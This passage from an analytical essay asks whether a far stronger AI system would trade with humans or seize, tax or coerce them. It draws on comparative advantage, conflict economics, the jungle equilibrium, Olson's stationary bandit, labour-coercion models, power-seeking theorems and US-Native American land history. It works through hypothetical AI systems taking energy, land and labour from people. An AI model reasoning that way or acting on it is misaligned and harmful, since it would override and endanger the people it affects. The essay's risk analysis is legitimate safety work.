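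The hot-dog example shows how strong the incentive could be. Trade with the Sylvanians saves Freedonia one hour. Suppose settlers using Freedonian methods replaced the Sylvanians and also worked 45 hours. They could make their own hot dogs and buns in 26 hours, leaving 19 to spare. If they worked a tenth of that spare time for Freedonia, it would gain 1.9 hours, nearly twice what it had gained from trade. Ricardo's reason for trade would not apply, because the settlers would have the same relative costs as Freedonia. Freedonia would benefit because the settlers produced more than the Sylvanians and gave it some of their output.

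To replace the Sylvanians, Freedonia would also have to remove them, bring in the settlers and do without trade in the meantime. An extra 0.9 hours in every round is worth 9 hours now at a discount factor of 0.9, so Freedonia would gain from replacement only if the effort and lost trade together were worth less than 9 hours of work. For human conquerors the total was usually much larger, because it takes about two decades to raise and train a new generation of workers. An AI system that could copy its software and build robots would mainly have to pay for hardware.

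A power that replaced its trading partner would also have to trust the replacement. Britain's settlers in North America, for example, eventually fought a war of independence against it. Copies of an AI system might be more reliable if they kept its goals, but that isn't certain. Salib and Goldstein also cite earlier work by Salib arguing that AI systems may have reasons not to copy themselves. A system that feared being displaced by its own copies might prefer to keep a less productive partner that was easier to control.

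### The case for continued human work

Salib and Goldstein give two reasons why human labour could stay valuable for longer than many people expect. The first is that AI systems may not overtake humans at everything at once. Training data for some jobs may be scarce, robots may be worse than human hands at delicate work, and AI systems have failed unexpectedly at tasks that looked easy. More speculatively, systems trained on human writing might come to prefer that humans do certain things. Salib and Goldstein don't expect these advantages to last forever, so they rely mostly on the second reason, comparative advantage.

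Salib and Goldstein illustrate comparative advantage with two professionals. Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but Betty, an accountant who takes a full hour, will do it for $300. Alice would give up $500 of legal fees by doing the return herself, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. A very capable AI system could be in Alice's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers better than any human, but piloting repair robots would use computing time that it could otherwise spend on primes. It might therefore trade with humans for the repairs, perhaps offering a vaccine formula that it could produce with little effort.

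Their argument implies that a more capable system could have more reason to delegate because its time is worth more, but this depends on which of its abilities improve. If Alice becomes ten times faster at both law and taxes, and her fees for each case stay the same, she earns $10,000 an hour but needs only three minutes for the tax return. Doing it herself still costs her $500, so she still saves $200 by paying Betty $300. If Alice becomes ten times faster at law but a hundred times faster at taxes, the return takes her 18 seconds and costs her $50, so she has no reason to hire Betty. Human workers therefore lose when AI systems improve fastest at the work humans do, and gain when the fastest improvement is in other work.

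Salib and Goldstein set two conditions for this kind of trade to continue. First, a scarce resource must limit what the AI system can do, and human workers must not use up much of it. Second, the system must still have valuable uses for an extra unit of that resource. Primes never run out, so the imaginary system always has another use for its computing time, but an AI system with more limited aims might not.

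Computer chips would meet the requirement that humans not compete for the scarce resource, because people don't need chips to live, but energy would not meet it. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI system short of energy would rather do the work itself, since it would use less energy than the humans it might employ. In that case, they say, the system would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power production and leave humans to starve.

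Smith's argument also depends on the limited supply of computing power. He compares a human doctor whose one-hour appointment is worth $200 with an AI system whose appointment is worth $1,000. The computing power needed for the appointment could produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering instead. Leaving the appointment to the human doctor makes sense, even though the AI system's appointment is worth five times as much, because the engineering and the human appointment together produce $2,200.

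The conclusion would change if the computing power's other uses were less valuable. It is better to use it for engineering and leave medicine to the human only while its next best use is worth more than $800. If companies built enough data centres to do all the valuable engineering, the next best use might be worth $500, and the AI system would take over the appointment. Smith replies that abundant AI would also make society richer, and that people would spend their new wealth in ways that kept raising the value of the best uses of computing power. He is right that cheaper chips don't by themselves make the next best use worthless. Whether new demand keeps pace with supply is an empirical question that can't be settled by appeal to comparative advantage.

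Smith accepts that the argument can fail. If energy were the only limit on computing power, AI owners might bid up its price until ordinary people could not afford food. He mentions agribusiness on the Colorado River, whose water use has sometimes left nearby households short, and the Indian famine of the late nineteenth century, which cash crops are thought to have worsened. He thinks computing power is more likely to stay scarce because chip factories have become steadily more expensive while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy is limiting production.

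When he reposted the essay two years later, Smith said that the main economic danger was AI using up the land and energy that people need, and called for legal limits on data centres. He also assumes that humans own the AI systems and receive the profits, and he thinks it unlikely that a few AI owners with robot armies could overthrow their governments. His defence therefore mainly concerns jobs in a country where the law still works. A limit on data centres would not protect anyone's food supply from an AI system strong enough to ignore it. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a response to Smith, argues more broadly that the model's simplifying assumptions break down so far from the situations it was built for.

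### What recent economic models say about wages

Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* looks at whole jobs instead of separate tasks. An AI system may write, summarise and program faster than a person, which is bad news for anyone whose job consists only of such tasks. But time limits a person's output, while computing power limits an AI system's, and Econlib argues that this difference is enough to leave humans a place in many jobs.

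Salib and Goldstein also cite a 2025 working paper on economic growth by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek for the view, common among economists, that labour and capital are complements, meaning that more machines make workers more valuable. If machines were close substitutes for workers, the share of income that goes to wages should have fallen a great deal as machines multiplied, and it hasn't. Salib and Goldstein add that sectors that still depend on human labour can take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper, which economists call the Baumol effect. Agriculture and manufacturing, for example, became much more efficient in the twentieth century, and their share of the economy shrank.

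This is good evidence about machines that needed people to run them, but weaker evidence about machines that don't. Economists building on a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs treat the two cases separately, assuming there is more computing power than there are problems worth using it on. If AI systems cannot work on their own, and every piece of work still requires some human judgment, responsibility or physical action, then human time is the scarce input, everybody has work, and all income goes to labour. Wages also become more equal, because expert knowledge adds less when anyone can get help from capable AI.

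If the systems can work on their own, the only people still employed are those who can solve problems the systems can't, and there are fewer of them as the systems improve. Most labour earns little. Computing power is so plentiful that it earns nothing, and the income goes to whoever owns the scarce opportunities to use it. Smith believes rising demand would prevent this. An AI system that needed a person for every piece of work could not easily do without people, whatever its military strength. A system that can work on its own would be much freer to threaten humans, and it would also make most human labour cheap.

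### Would humans trade with ants?

People who doubt that a superhuman AI system would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks the two species don't trade because they cannot communicate, rather than because ants have nothing useful to offer. Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, repairing small cracks and checking walls for leaks. People cannot get these services by robbing an ant nest, which contains little besides dirt and crumbs.

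Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar, and she allows $5 for their wages. She calculates that a colony could move about 70 grams a day, based on how quickly one strips a small carcass. That is more than the 50 grams of crumbs she guesses are on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners in the United States cost around $35 an hour. These rough estimates make it plausible that a much weaker species could have something worth buying.

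A machine could change this result. If a small robot did the same cleaning for $2 a day, nobody would pay the ants more than $2, which would not cover their $3 of food. The ants might still accept if they could forage for themselves, provided nobody wanted the ground they foraged on. Critics of Grace's argument have made the related point that people who could talk to ants might soon breed ants that ate less, or build something better. Grace concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to humans.

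Other critics question whether communication is the obstacle. An ant that understood English might still be unable to follow complicated instructions or remember an agreement. Humans could be in a similar position if an AI system wanted work that depended on ideas they couldn't grasp. Grace partly anticipates this objection. She suggests that ants may lack the necessary concepts and memory as well as a language, but thinks useful bargains require very few concepts and little memory. For example, both sides would benefit greatly if people could tell ants to leave a house or be killed.

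That example is closer to a threat than to employment. Suppose poisoning a nest costs $20 and the ants offer to leave for $1. The householder would save $19 by paying. But if the ants believe the threat, they will leave for nothing, and the householder may regard a demand for payment as extortion. Communication then saves the ants' lives, but they lose their home and receive nothing for it.

Mosquitoes are a somewhat better comparison for Grace's side. If people could agree to supply mosquitoes with stored animal blood in return for not being bitten, both species would benefit, and the blood might well cost less than eradication. The obstacle is again that the two species have no way to make the agreement. But people would supply the blood to prevent harm, so the offer would last only as long as mosquitoes could do harm and eradication remained expensive. The example shows little about what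 humans could earn by working for an AI system.

The animals that people communicate with best are a harder case for Grace's argument. A sheepdog understands what a farmer wants and gets fed for doing it, but it cannot choose to work on another farm, and the farmer decides whether it may breed. Beekeepers communicate much less with their bees but still manage them closely, taking the honey and often leaving cheaper syrup in its place. Dogs' ability to understand instructions made them far more useful to humans than ants are, and people responded by owning them.

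## Taking, taxing and forcing: the alternatives to trade

A stronger party that wants something from a weaker one can trade for it, seize it, demand it every year as tribute, or force the weaker party to produce it. The trade-or-take comparison covers only the first two. That makes trade look safer than it is, because a stronger party that decides against seizure may still prefer tribute or forced labour to trade.

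Seizure, tribute and forced labour all depend on the stronger party being able to win a fight, or on the weaker party believing it would lose one. How much the stronger party would use up or lose in winning therefore matters for all three.

### What a lead in weapons buys

With m standing for the stronger party's technical lead, the earlier contest success function becomes

p = m·s / (m·s + w),

where s and w are the stronger and weaker sides' fighting efforts and m equals ψ/(1 − ψ). At m = 10, one unit of the stronger side's effort counts for as much as ten units of the weaker side's.

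The table below reuses the earlier invented figures. Each party's holdings are worth 100 to the stronger party, an army costs 10, victory destroys a fifth of the prize, and the loser of a war loses everything. In the last row the weaker side's effort stays at 10.

| Technical lead, m | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning at equal effort | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| Expected gain from taking | −20 | 54 | 70 |
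| Value of trade | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Better choice | Trade | Take | Take |
| Effort needed for a 99% chance | 990 | 99 | 0.99 |

At equal effort, the stronger party gains more from taking than from trade once its lead passes fivefold. Raising the lead from 10 to 1,000 adds only 9 percentage points to its chance of winning, but greatly reduces the effort needed to be nearly certain of winning. With a tenfold lead, a cautious party that refused to attack without a 99 percent chance of winning would have to spend 99, about as much as the prize is worth. With a thousandfold lead it would spend less than 1, so caution would do little to restrain it.

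*Economics of Conflict*, a survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), shows that the ratio form of these formulas follows from reasonable assumptions, such as that effort predicts performance in battle only roughly. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of such functions, so the table shows only the direction in which a technical lead pushes the decision.

### When the weaker side fights harder

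The weaker side can put more effort into a conflict than the stronger side does. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put more of their resources into the struggle.

In a model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas present, two parties each divide their resources between guns and producing goods, and their guns determine how they share all the goods they produce. Suppose they are equally productive, and one starts with 140 units of resources and the other with 60. A unit spent on guns reduces the common output by one unit, whoever spends it, so both have the same reason to arm. Each makes 50 guns, which takes about a third of the rich party's resources and five-sixths of the poor party's. They use the rest to produce 100 units of goods, and each gets 50.

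The poor party has caught up with the rich one, but it would have had 60 if the two had left each other alone. Whether conflict makes it better off depends on how decisive fighting is. Economists represent decisiveness by raising both sides' efforts to a power k, and when k is low, even a large superiority in guns gives only a modest advantage. At k = 0.5, parties that start with 150 and 50 would make about 33 guns each and end up with 67 each, so the poor party would gain a third and the rich party would lose more than half. Hirshleifer uses the paradox to explain why political systems redistribute income from rich to poor.

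The result weakens if the poor party has too few resources to match the rich party's guns. At k = 1, the value in the first example, it needs more than a third of what the rich party has. But it can still gain below that limit. With 10 units against 190, the poor party would put everything into guns and end up with about 35, because the rich party would find it worthwhile to make only about 35 guns. According to Hirshleifer, the richer side gains relative to the poorer only when conflict is decisive enough.

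A lead in weapons hurts the weaker side more than a lead in wealth does. Suppose both parties start with 100 units and k = 1, but each of the stronger party's guns is worth m of the weaker party's. The weaker party then makes √m times as many guns as the stronger, but the stronger party still gets a share of √m/(√m + 1).

| Technical lead, m | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger party's guns | 50 | 24 | 3 |
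| Weaker party's guns | 50 | 76 | 97 |
| Goods the stronger party gets | 50 | 76 | 97 |
| Goods the weaker party gets | 50 | 24 | 3 |

At a thousandfold lead, the weaker party fights much harder than its opponent, as the paradox of power predicts, but it ends up with 3 percent of the goods.

The same model quantifies the earlier observation that productive parties tend to arm less. With equal weapons and k = 1, a party that is four times as productive as its rival gets only a third of the output. This is some comfort to a weaker party whose rival is only better at producing. The weaker party loses this advantage if the rival's weapons are also four times as good, and AI is general enough that it might well improve both production and weapons.

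### Peace with one side armed

*Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) found that two parties without property rights may choose not to fight even if they interact only once, but that one can dominate the other even when they cooperate.

Whether the parties arm depends largely on how much the first gun improves the chance of winning. In the ratio form, a party with one gun is certain to beat a party with none, so somebody always arms. In another common form, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' guns, and a small difference may hardly matter. Suppose each party has 100 units of resources, both are equally productive, and a lead of ten guns gives only a 52.5 percent chance of winning. A party that armed would then give up goods worth at least as much as the extra share it would win, so neither arms and each ends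 up with 100.

Now suppose one party becomes half as productive. It gives up less by arming, so it makes about 44 guns. The more productive party would still lose more than it gained by arming in response, so it stays unarmed. Together they produce 128 units of goods, of which the armed party gets 78 and the unarmed party 50. With secure property, they would have had 50 and 100 respectively. No fighting occurs, so an outside observer might conclude that the two were cooperating.

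### An economy governed by force

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, model the extreme case, in which a stronger person can take anything a weaker person has without losing anything. The model has a fixed stock of goods and a group of people who differ in strength, and everybody knows the ranking. Each person has preferences among goods and a limit on how much he or she can consume.

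A jungle equilibrium is an allocation in which nobody wants to take anything they could take, either from a weaker person or from unclaimed goods. One always exists, and it can be found by letting the strongest person choose the best bundle he or she can consume, then letting the second strongest choose from what is left, and so on down the ranking. Under standard assumptions about preferences, this is the only equilibrium.

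In one of their examples, each person gets one house. Suppose Ana is stronger than Ben, who is stronger than Carla, and they rank three houses as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | House in the jungle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hill | River | Marsh | Hill |
| Ben | Hill | River | Marsh | River |
| Carla | River | Hill | Marsh | Marsh |

Ben would rather have the hill house, but he cannot take it from Ana, and Carla cannot take anything from anyone. Economists call this allocation efficient because no other allocation would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Carla could move out of the marsh only if Ana or Ben got a worse house.

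The general proof takes people in the order they choose, from strongest to weakest. The strongest person already has the best bundle available, so any change to it would make that person worse off. With that bundle fixed, the second strongest person also has the best bundle available, and so on down to the weakest. So no other allocation can make someone better off without making someone stronger worse off.

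Efficiency doesn't protect Carla, because it doesn't put her interests above Ana's convenience. Suppose the three also have ten loaves of bread, and Ana can eat six and Ben four, so Carla gets none and starves. That outcome is efficient too, since any bread for Carla would have to come from someone who wants it. Now suppose secure property rights replace the jungle, and Carla owns the hill house, Ben the river house and Ana the marsh house. Carla and Ben would swap, and Ana would stay in the marsh. That is also efficient, although the strongest person has the worst house.

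In his closing comments, Rubinstein describes the paper as a rhetorical exercise. Economics students learn that competitive markets are efficient, and often hear this as praise. The same result holds in the jungle, but few people would hear it as praise there. How good either system is depends on the property or strength people bring to it.

One assumption that matters when applying the model to a very strong party is that consumption is limited. Without that limit, Piccione and Rubinstein say, the model would be uninteresting, because the strongest person would take everything and leave nothing for the weak. They point out that people can physically consume only so much, but concede that the desire for wealth has no such bound. The imaginary AI system that hunts for prime numbers would have no natural limit either.

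The second is that the stronger party loses nothing by using force. Rubinstein defends this by arguing that if everyone knows who would win, a stronger person can persuade a weaker one to hand over goods without resistance. In the trade-or-take comparison, p is 1 and F is 0, so the stronger party has no reason to pay for anything it can take.

The efficiency result is also less secure once people have to make the goods. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that it still holds in a version with production, but Piccione warns that a strong person may have several ways of making what he or she wants and no reason to choose the one that leaves most for others. Ana could catch all the fish she can eat with a line, or she could drain the lake. If she finds both methods equally easy, she has no reason to choose the line, even though draining the lake would leave Ben and Carla without supper. A stronger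 party can therefore do the weak great harm even if it bears them no ill will and has no further use for their property.

### Leaving the weak something to tax

The jungle model doesn't explain why the weak would keep producing goods that others will take. People stop planting if they expect to lose the harvest. The economist Mancur Olson used this to explain why a robber might restrain himself. A roving bandit takes whatever he can carry and moves on, while a stationary bandit settles in one place, keeps other bandits out, and takes a share every year. The stationary bandit collects more over time if he leaves people a reason to work. Olson thought autocratic government began this way.

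Suppose a village would harvest 100 units a year if nobody taxed it, and each percentage point of tax reduces the harvest by one unit. A 30 percent tax brings in 21 units, because the harvest falls to 70. A 70 percent tax also brings in 21. The bandit gets the most at 50 percent, when he takes 25 of the 50 units harvested.

A bandit who arrived just before an untaxed harvest and took all of it would get 100 units once and nothing afterwards. Taking 25 every year is worth 250 at a discount factor of 0.9, so a patient bandit stays and taxes. He would take everything only if his discount factor were below 0.75.

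The stationary bandit may even improve the village. If an irrigation ditch raised the harvest from 50 to 75, his share would rise by 12.5 units a year, so he would spend up to that much on it. But he wouldn't pay for a ditch that cost 20, even though the village as a whole would gain 25.

He is interested only in the villagers' survival and output. He has a reason to disarm them and to prevent them from leaving, since he would have to lower his taxes if they could move somewhere with lower ones. Like a trading partner's, his restraint lasts only while he has no better use for the land.

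Patience does not always favour restraint either. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe models in which parties that care more about the future are more likely to fight, because one victory can change their relative positions for many years.

Tribute has a further disadvantage for the weaker side. If wealth brings power, each payment makes the recipient more dangerous, so the payer may do better to fight before paying. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, call this problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. The case for fighting first assumes that fighting offers some hope. Baliga and Sjöström also show that if both sides know the balance of power, they can both accept a division in proportion to military strength. With a thousandfold technical lead and equal effort, the weaker side's share would be about a tenth of one percent.

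### Forcing the weak to work

Tribute leaves the weaker party to organise its own work, whereas under forced labour the stronger party decides what the work will be. Rubinstein rejects the objection that labour is different from other goods and so doesn't belong in the jungle, citing the long history of slavery.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer and a worker who can accept or refuse a job. An ordinary employer gets the worker to accept by making the job more attractive, but a coercive employer can instead spend money on making refusal worse. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this spending "guns", although it could also pay for guards, fences or a law against running away.

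Suppose a worker could earn a living worth 50 elsewhere. If threats reduce the value of refusing to 20, the employer can offer 30 less and the worker will still accept. The employer gains as long as the threats cost less than 30. If they cost 10, the employer is 20 better off and the worker 30 worse off, so together they lose 10. In the full model, too, coercion always reduces total welfare.

The model only partly supports the common objection that people who work under threat do as little as they can. In the model, coercion increases effort, because an employer who can impose worse terms finds it cheaper to demand hard work. Hard work also makes coercion more profitable, because a worker who succeeds more often earns a reward more often, and threats let the employer keep that reward small.

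This explains why Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coercion falls when workers have better alternatives. Employers then have to pay more for effort, so they demand less of it, and threats save them less money. Greater demand for what the workers produce can increase coercion, because each hour of forced work is then worth more to the employer.

When workers become scarce, the price of what they produce rises, which encourages coercion, but their alternatives also improve, which discourages it. Historians have disagreed about which effect prevails. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that coercion increases overall only if scarcity's direct effect on the price of output is larger than its effect on the workers' alternatives. This complicates the first premise of the argument that trade keeps the strong peaceful. If the weaker party has something the stronger party wants, the stronger party has a reason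 to pay for it, but equally a reason to use force. The weaker party has much control over which happens only if it can go elsewhere.

An AI system that controlled most land, energy and housing might not need guns to coerce people. If refusing a job meant having nowhere to live, people would accept almost any terms, and every contract would look voluntary. More trade wouldn't necessarily help them. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, slaves are worse off when employers can buy and sell them.

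In the model, however, coercion is less viable in industries where workers have to invest in a particular working relationship, for instance by learning skills that only one employer needs. Workers have little reason to learn such skills if they expect to lose the benefit. Humans who offered an AI system skills of this kind would be somewhat better protected than humans who did work such as loading trucks, provided the system couldn't acquire the skills without them.

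### Choosing among the four

Suppose a stronger party compares the annual return from each option. The figures below are invented and leave out the initial cost of conquest. For tribute, forced labour and seizure, the first number is the income after feeding any workers, and the second is the cost of using force.

| | Force is expensive | Force is cheap | Force is cheap and machines are capable |
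|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tribute | 25 − 20 = 5 | 25 − 2 = 23 | 25 − 2 = 23 |
| Forced labour | 40 − 40 = 0 | 40 − 5 = 35 | 40 − 5 = 35 |
| Seizure of the land | 20 − 20 = 0 | 20 − 2 = 18 | 200 − 2 = 198 |

Trade wins in the first column because tribute and forced labour, which would both bring in more before costs, are too expensive to enforce. In the second column, the stronger party does best to keep the weaker party alive and make it work, because forced labour earns it 35 a year and trade would earn only 10. In the third column, machines make the land far more valuable, and the people living on it become an obstacle.

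The second column also matters, though arguments about whether a powerful AI system would destroy humanity often focus on the difference between the first and third. Showing that humans would be useful to such a system rules out some reasons for killing them, but it doesn't establish that the system would deal with them by contract.

### Greater efficiency, greater temptation

Stuart Armstrong's short essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* applies the comparison between trading and taking to AI. In its example, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI system needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, both gain. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the system gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

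But the system could have used the person's 10,000 joules to make 500 videos. It prefers trading to not trading, but would much rather take the person's energy than do either. Armstrong adds that if the person could make a hundred videos a day and the world would last only one day, the system would attempt a seizure even with a one in 50,000 chance of success.

That last figure probably overstates the temptation. A hundred videos take the person a million joules, which the system could turn into 50,000 videos. At odds of one in 50,000, its expected gain is a single video. If a failed attempt also meant losing the day's trade, the system would lose the 1,000 joules that trade saves it, enough for 50 videos, so it would need odds of at least about one in 1,000. Greater efficiency would still lower the odds it needs. If the system became ten times as efficient at making both goods, a day's trade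 would save it only 100 joules, but it could still take the same million joules from the person. Odds of one in 10,000 would then be enough.

The larger assumption is that the system would lose almost nothing if its attempt failed. Suppose instead that it has a million joules and would lose them all. Success would double its energy, while peaceful trade would leave it with the equivalent of 1,001,000 joules. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 50.05 percent. Trade raises that threshold by only 0.05 percentage points, from 50 percent, so nearly all of the person's safety comes from the system's risk of losing what it has.

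Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion. If people already have guarantees that protect them, comparative advantage will lead the AI system to trade with them, but it won't make them any safer. He also explains why trade between countries can look more hopeful. Few countries are better than others at everything, and never by such a large margin. Much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which are hard to take over intact. Wars damage the attacker, governments seldom plan for the distant future, and leaders have to persuade their citizens. An AI system could lack several of these restraints, although its designers might add others.

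### Systems that want less

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, analyzes the risk of aggression by comparing the outcomes of cooperation, successful aggression and failed aggression. The title refers to Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would have reasons to acquire resources and protect themselves, because both help with most goals.

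If a system rates cooperation at C, successful aggression at W and failed aggression at L, it prefers aggression when its chance of success is above (C − L)/(W − L). A hypothetical system that wants as many resources as possible might rate failure at 0, cooperation at 1 and success at 100. It would attack if its chance of success were above 1 percent. A system that wanted only enough electricity to run one data centre might rate cooperation at 99 on the same scale, and would attack only if its chance of success were above 99 percent.

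Shulman therefore suggests that if nobody can make AI systems robustly safe, building systems whose demands can be met with few resources might still help. This would apply the jungle model's limit on consumption as a safety measure. He also suggests that people could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a potentially threatening system would get from cooperation and what it would get from successful aggression.

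Modest demands do most to discourage an attack when the outcome of a fight is uncertain. A thousandfold technical lead gives a 99.9 percent chance of winning at equal effort, which is enough to make attacking worthwhile even for the system that rates cooperation at 99. The consequences of failure also matter. If that system rated failure at 98, perhaps because nobody could punish it much, it would attack whenever its chance of winning was above 50 percent.

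It is also hard to say what counts as enough. A system that wants to be certain of having electricity forever might see every power station it doesn't control as a risk. A system that only has to reach an acceptable result may still do so by dangerous means. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) points out that it could do this by building a second, powerful system that has no such limit.

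### A theorem about leaving people alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. They divide the universe into regions, one of which humans might occupy. An agent chooses actions in every region, and its options depend on its resources, such as energy, matter or technology. It cares only about the final state of the universe, and its total utility is the sum of the values it gives to each region's final state.

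Their central concept is the "cheap lunch", a plan for a region that returns all the resources it uses and produces something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to build but eventually generate more than that. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in the human region, a cheap lunch exists there, and the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal plan extracts resources from the human region.

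The result still holds if the agent cares a little about human welfare in the region, provided the resources are valuable enough to it elsewhere. For example, if the best and worst possible states of the region differ by 5 units of utility to the agent, and the resources would add 8 units elsewhere, the agent will extract them.

They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each starting as a 0 or a 1. Burning a bit ruins it permanently but gives the agent one unit of energy, which it can spend to change a 0 into a 1. The agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose people live in a region containing 1010, and the agent cares only about another region, which contains 0000. The agent burns all four bits in the human region and uses the energy to turn the other region's 0000 into 1111.

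If the agent also values 1s in the human region, it will still interfere there, burning bits or turning them into 1s until at most one 0 remains. People who valued the original pattern lose it in both cases. An agent that wants something different for a region than its inhabitants do can be as destructive as an indifferent one.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer several more optimistic writers. J. Storrs Hall had argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically in order to benefit from trade and comparative advantage, and Mark Waser had argued that trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that an agent will trade, but only while trade brings in more than force or other means would. They consider it reasonable to expect trade as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

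They disagree with Frank Tipler, who thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would ignore humans. They reply that an agent could use the Earth's resources as well as distant ones, and would leave the Earth alone only if its resources weren't worth taking. They find that implausible, because a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average about 100 million joules in living matter.

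In the theorem, an agent "extracts resources" whenever it ends up with something new from a region, even by buying goods from the inhabitants. The theorem therefore shows only that the agent won't ignore people who have something useful. Whether it robs, taxes, enslaves or pays them depends on which option brings in the most, and the theorem doesn't determine that. The theorem also assumes that a cheap lunch exists. Against people who could defend themselves well, an attack might use up more than it produced.

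The agent is highly idealised as well. It knows the consequences of everything it does and always finds the best plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept no real system could do. Because only the final state counts, it is also perfectly patient. The model treats other agents only as predictable parts of the environment, so it offers little insight into rivals of similar strength.

Philosophers have since questioned how much we can learn about real AI systems from such results. Thorstad criticises this theorem, among others, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic, and concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the claim may have limited predictive value. A system with a reason to seek power may have a stronger reason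 not to, and we can't tell whether it does without knowing its goals, its chance of success and what it would lose by failing.

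## Trade and conquest between unequal societies

For about fifty years after independence, the United States acquired land from Native American nations mainly by treaty, often in return for payment. Later it relied increasingly on its army. Economists have used this change to study when a stronger side buys land and when it takes land by force, because the balance of power shifted so much within a century.

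### Raid or trade

In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why the two sides came to fight more often if both preferred a settlement. They adapted the economic theory of lawsuits, treating a battle on the frontier as the equivalent of a trial. In that theory, people usually settle to avoid the cost of a trial but go to court if they disagree enough about who would win.

Suppose, using invented figures, that settlers want land that both sides value at 100, and that fighting would cost the settlers 30 and the tribe 20. If both sides think the settlers have a 60 percent chance of winning, a war has an expected value of 30 to the settlers and 20 to the tribe. The settlers will therefore pay up to 70 for the land, and the tribe will accept anything above 20. Agreement is harder if each side is more confident of victory, as in the lower rows of the table, where the settlers put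 their chance of winning at 90 percent and the tribe puts its own at 50 percent.

| | Settlers bear the cost of war | An army bears most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers' own cost of fighting | 30 | 5 |
| Price range if the sides agree on the odds | 20 to 70 | 20 to 45 |
| Most the settlers will pay if they disagree | 40 | 15 |
| Least the tribe will accept if they disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Outcome if they disagree | Sale | War |

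The trade-or-take comparison treats the stronger party as a single decision-maker that pays the whole cost of fighting. On the frontier, the people who wanted the land could often leave the cost to others. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1792 that a war to satisfy a few intruders on Indian land would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". When taxpayers fund an army that fights for the settlers, the war is no cheaper for the country, but the settlers are less willing to buy land, so a disagreement that would have ended in a sale can become a war.

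The record broadly fits the model. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney's summary of Anderson and McChesney's figures. From 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. The number of battles rose sharply after the Civil War, and in 1871 Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations.

### Why the fighting increased

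Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the regular army. Before the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers who wanted Indian land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. A larger army spread the cost over the whole population and created a class of professional soldiers who stood to gain from war. The Mises Institute, itself hostile to standing armies, reports the paper's estimates that the army Congress established during the Mexican War added almost 12 battles a year and that the build-up before and during the Civil War added about 25, after allowing for population change and newly settled land.

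The army may not have caused these increases, since gold discoveries, railways and the settlement of the Plains came in the same decades. The government may also have sent troops west because it had already decided to take the land. Thomas DiLorenzo makes this objection in a polemical 2010 article, reposted on Barely A Blog, arguing that politicians wanted the army to clear a path for the railways. The army also shrank for a decade after 1867, although the wars continued, according to a US Army history on ibiblio.

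Soldiers didn't always take the settlers' side, either. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a history by Samuel Watson describes an army that spent more time protecting Indians from settlers than fighting them between the early 1820s and the Mexican War. But in the 1830s the same army marched the Cherokee out of Georgia. An army makes force easier to use against either side. Some wars also began when the United States hardly had an army. Papers of the War Department (2011) quotes Henry Knox, the first Secretary of War, who blamed them on settlers' encroachments and the revenge killings that followed.

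Anderson and McChesney's second explanation is property rights. As The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* summarises it, the farming nations of the East had clear claims to land that other tribes recognised, which made negotiation easy. The nations that followed the bison across the Plains had claims that were harder to define and enforce. But clear property rights don't stop a stronger party from refusing to pay. The Cherokee lost their land even though they farmed it, it was valuable, and its boundaries were well known.

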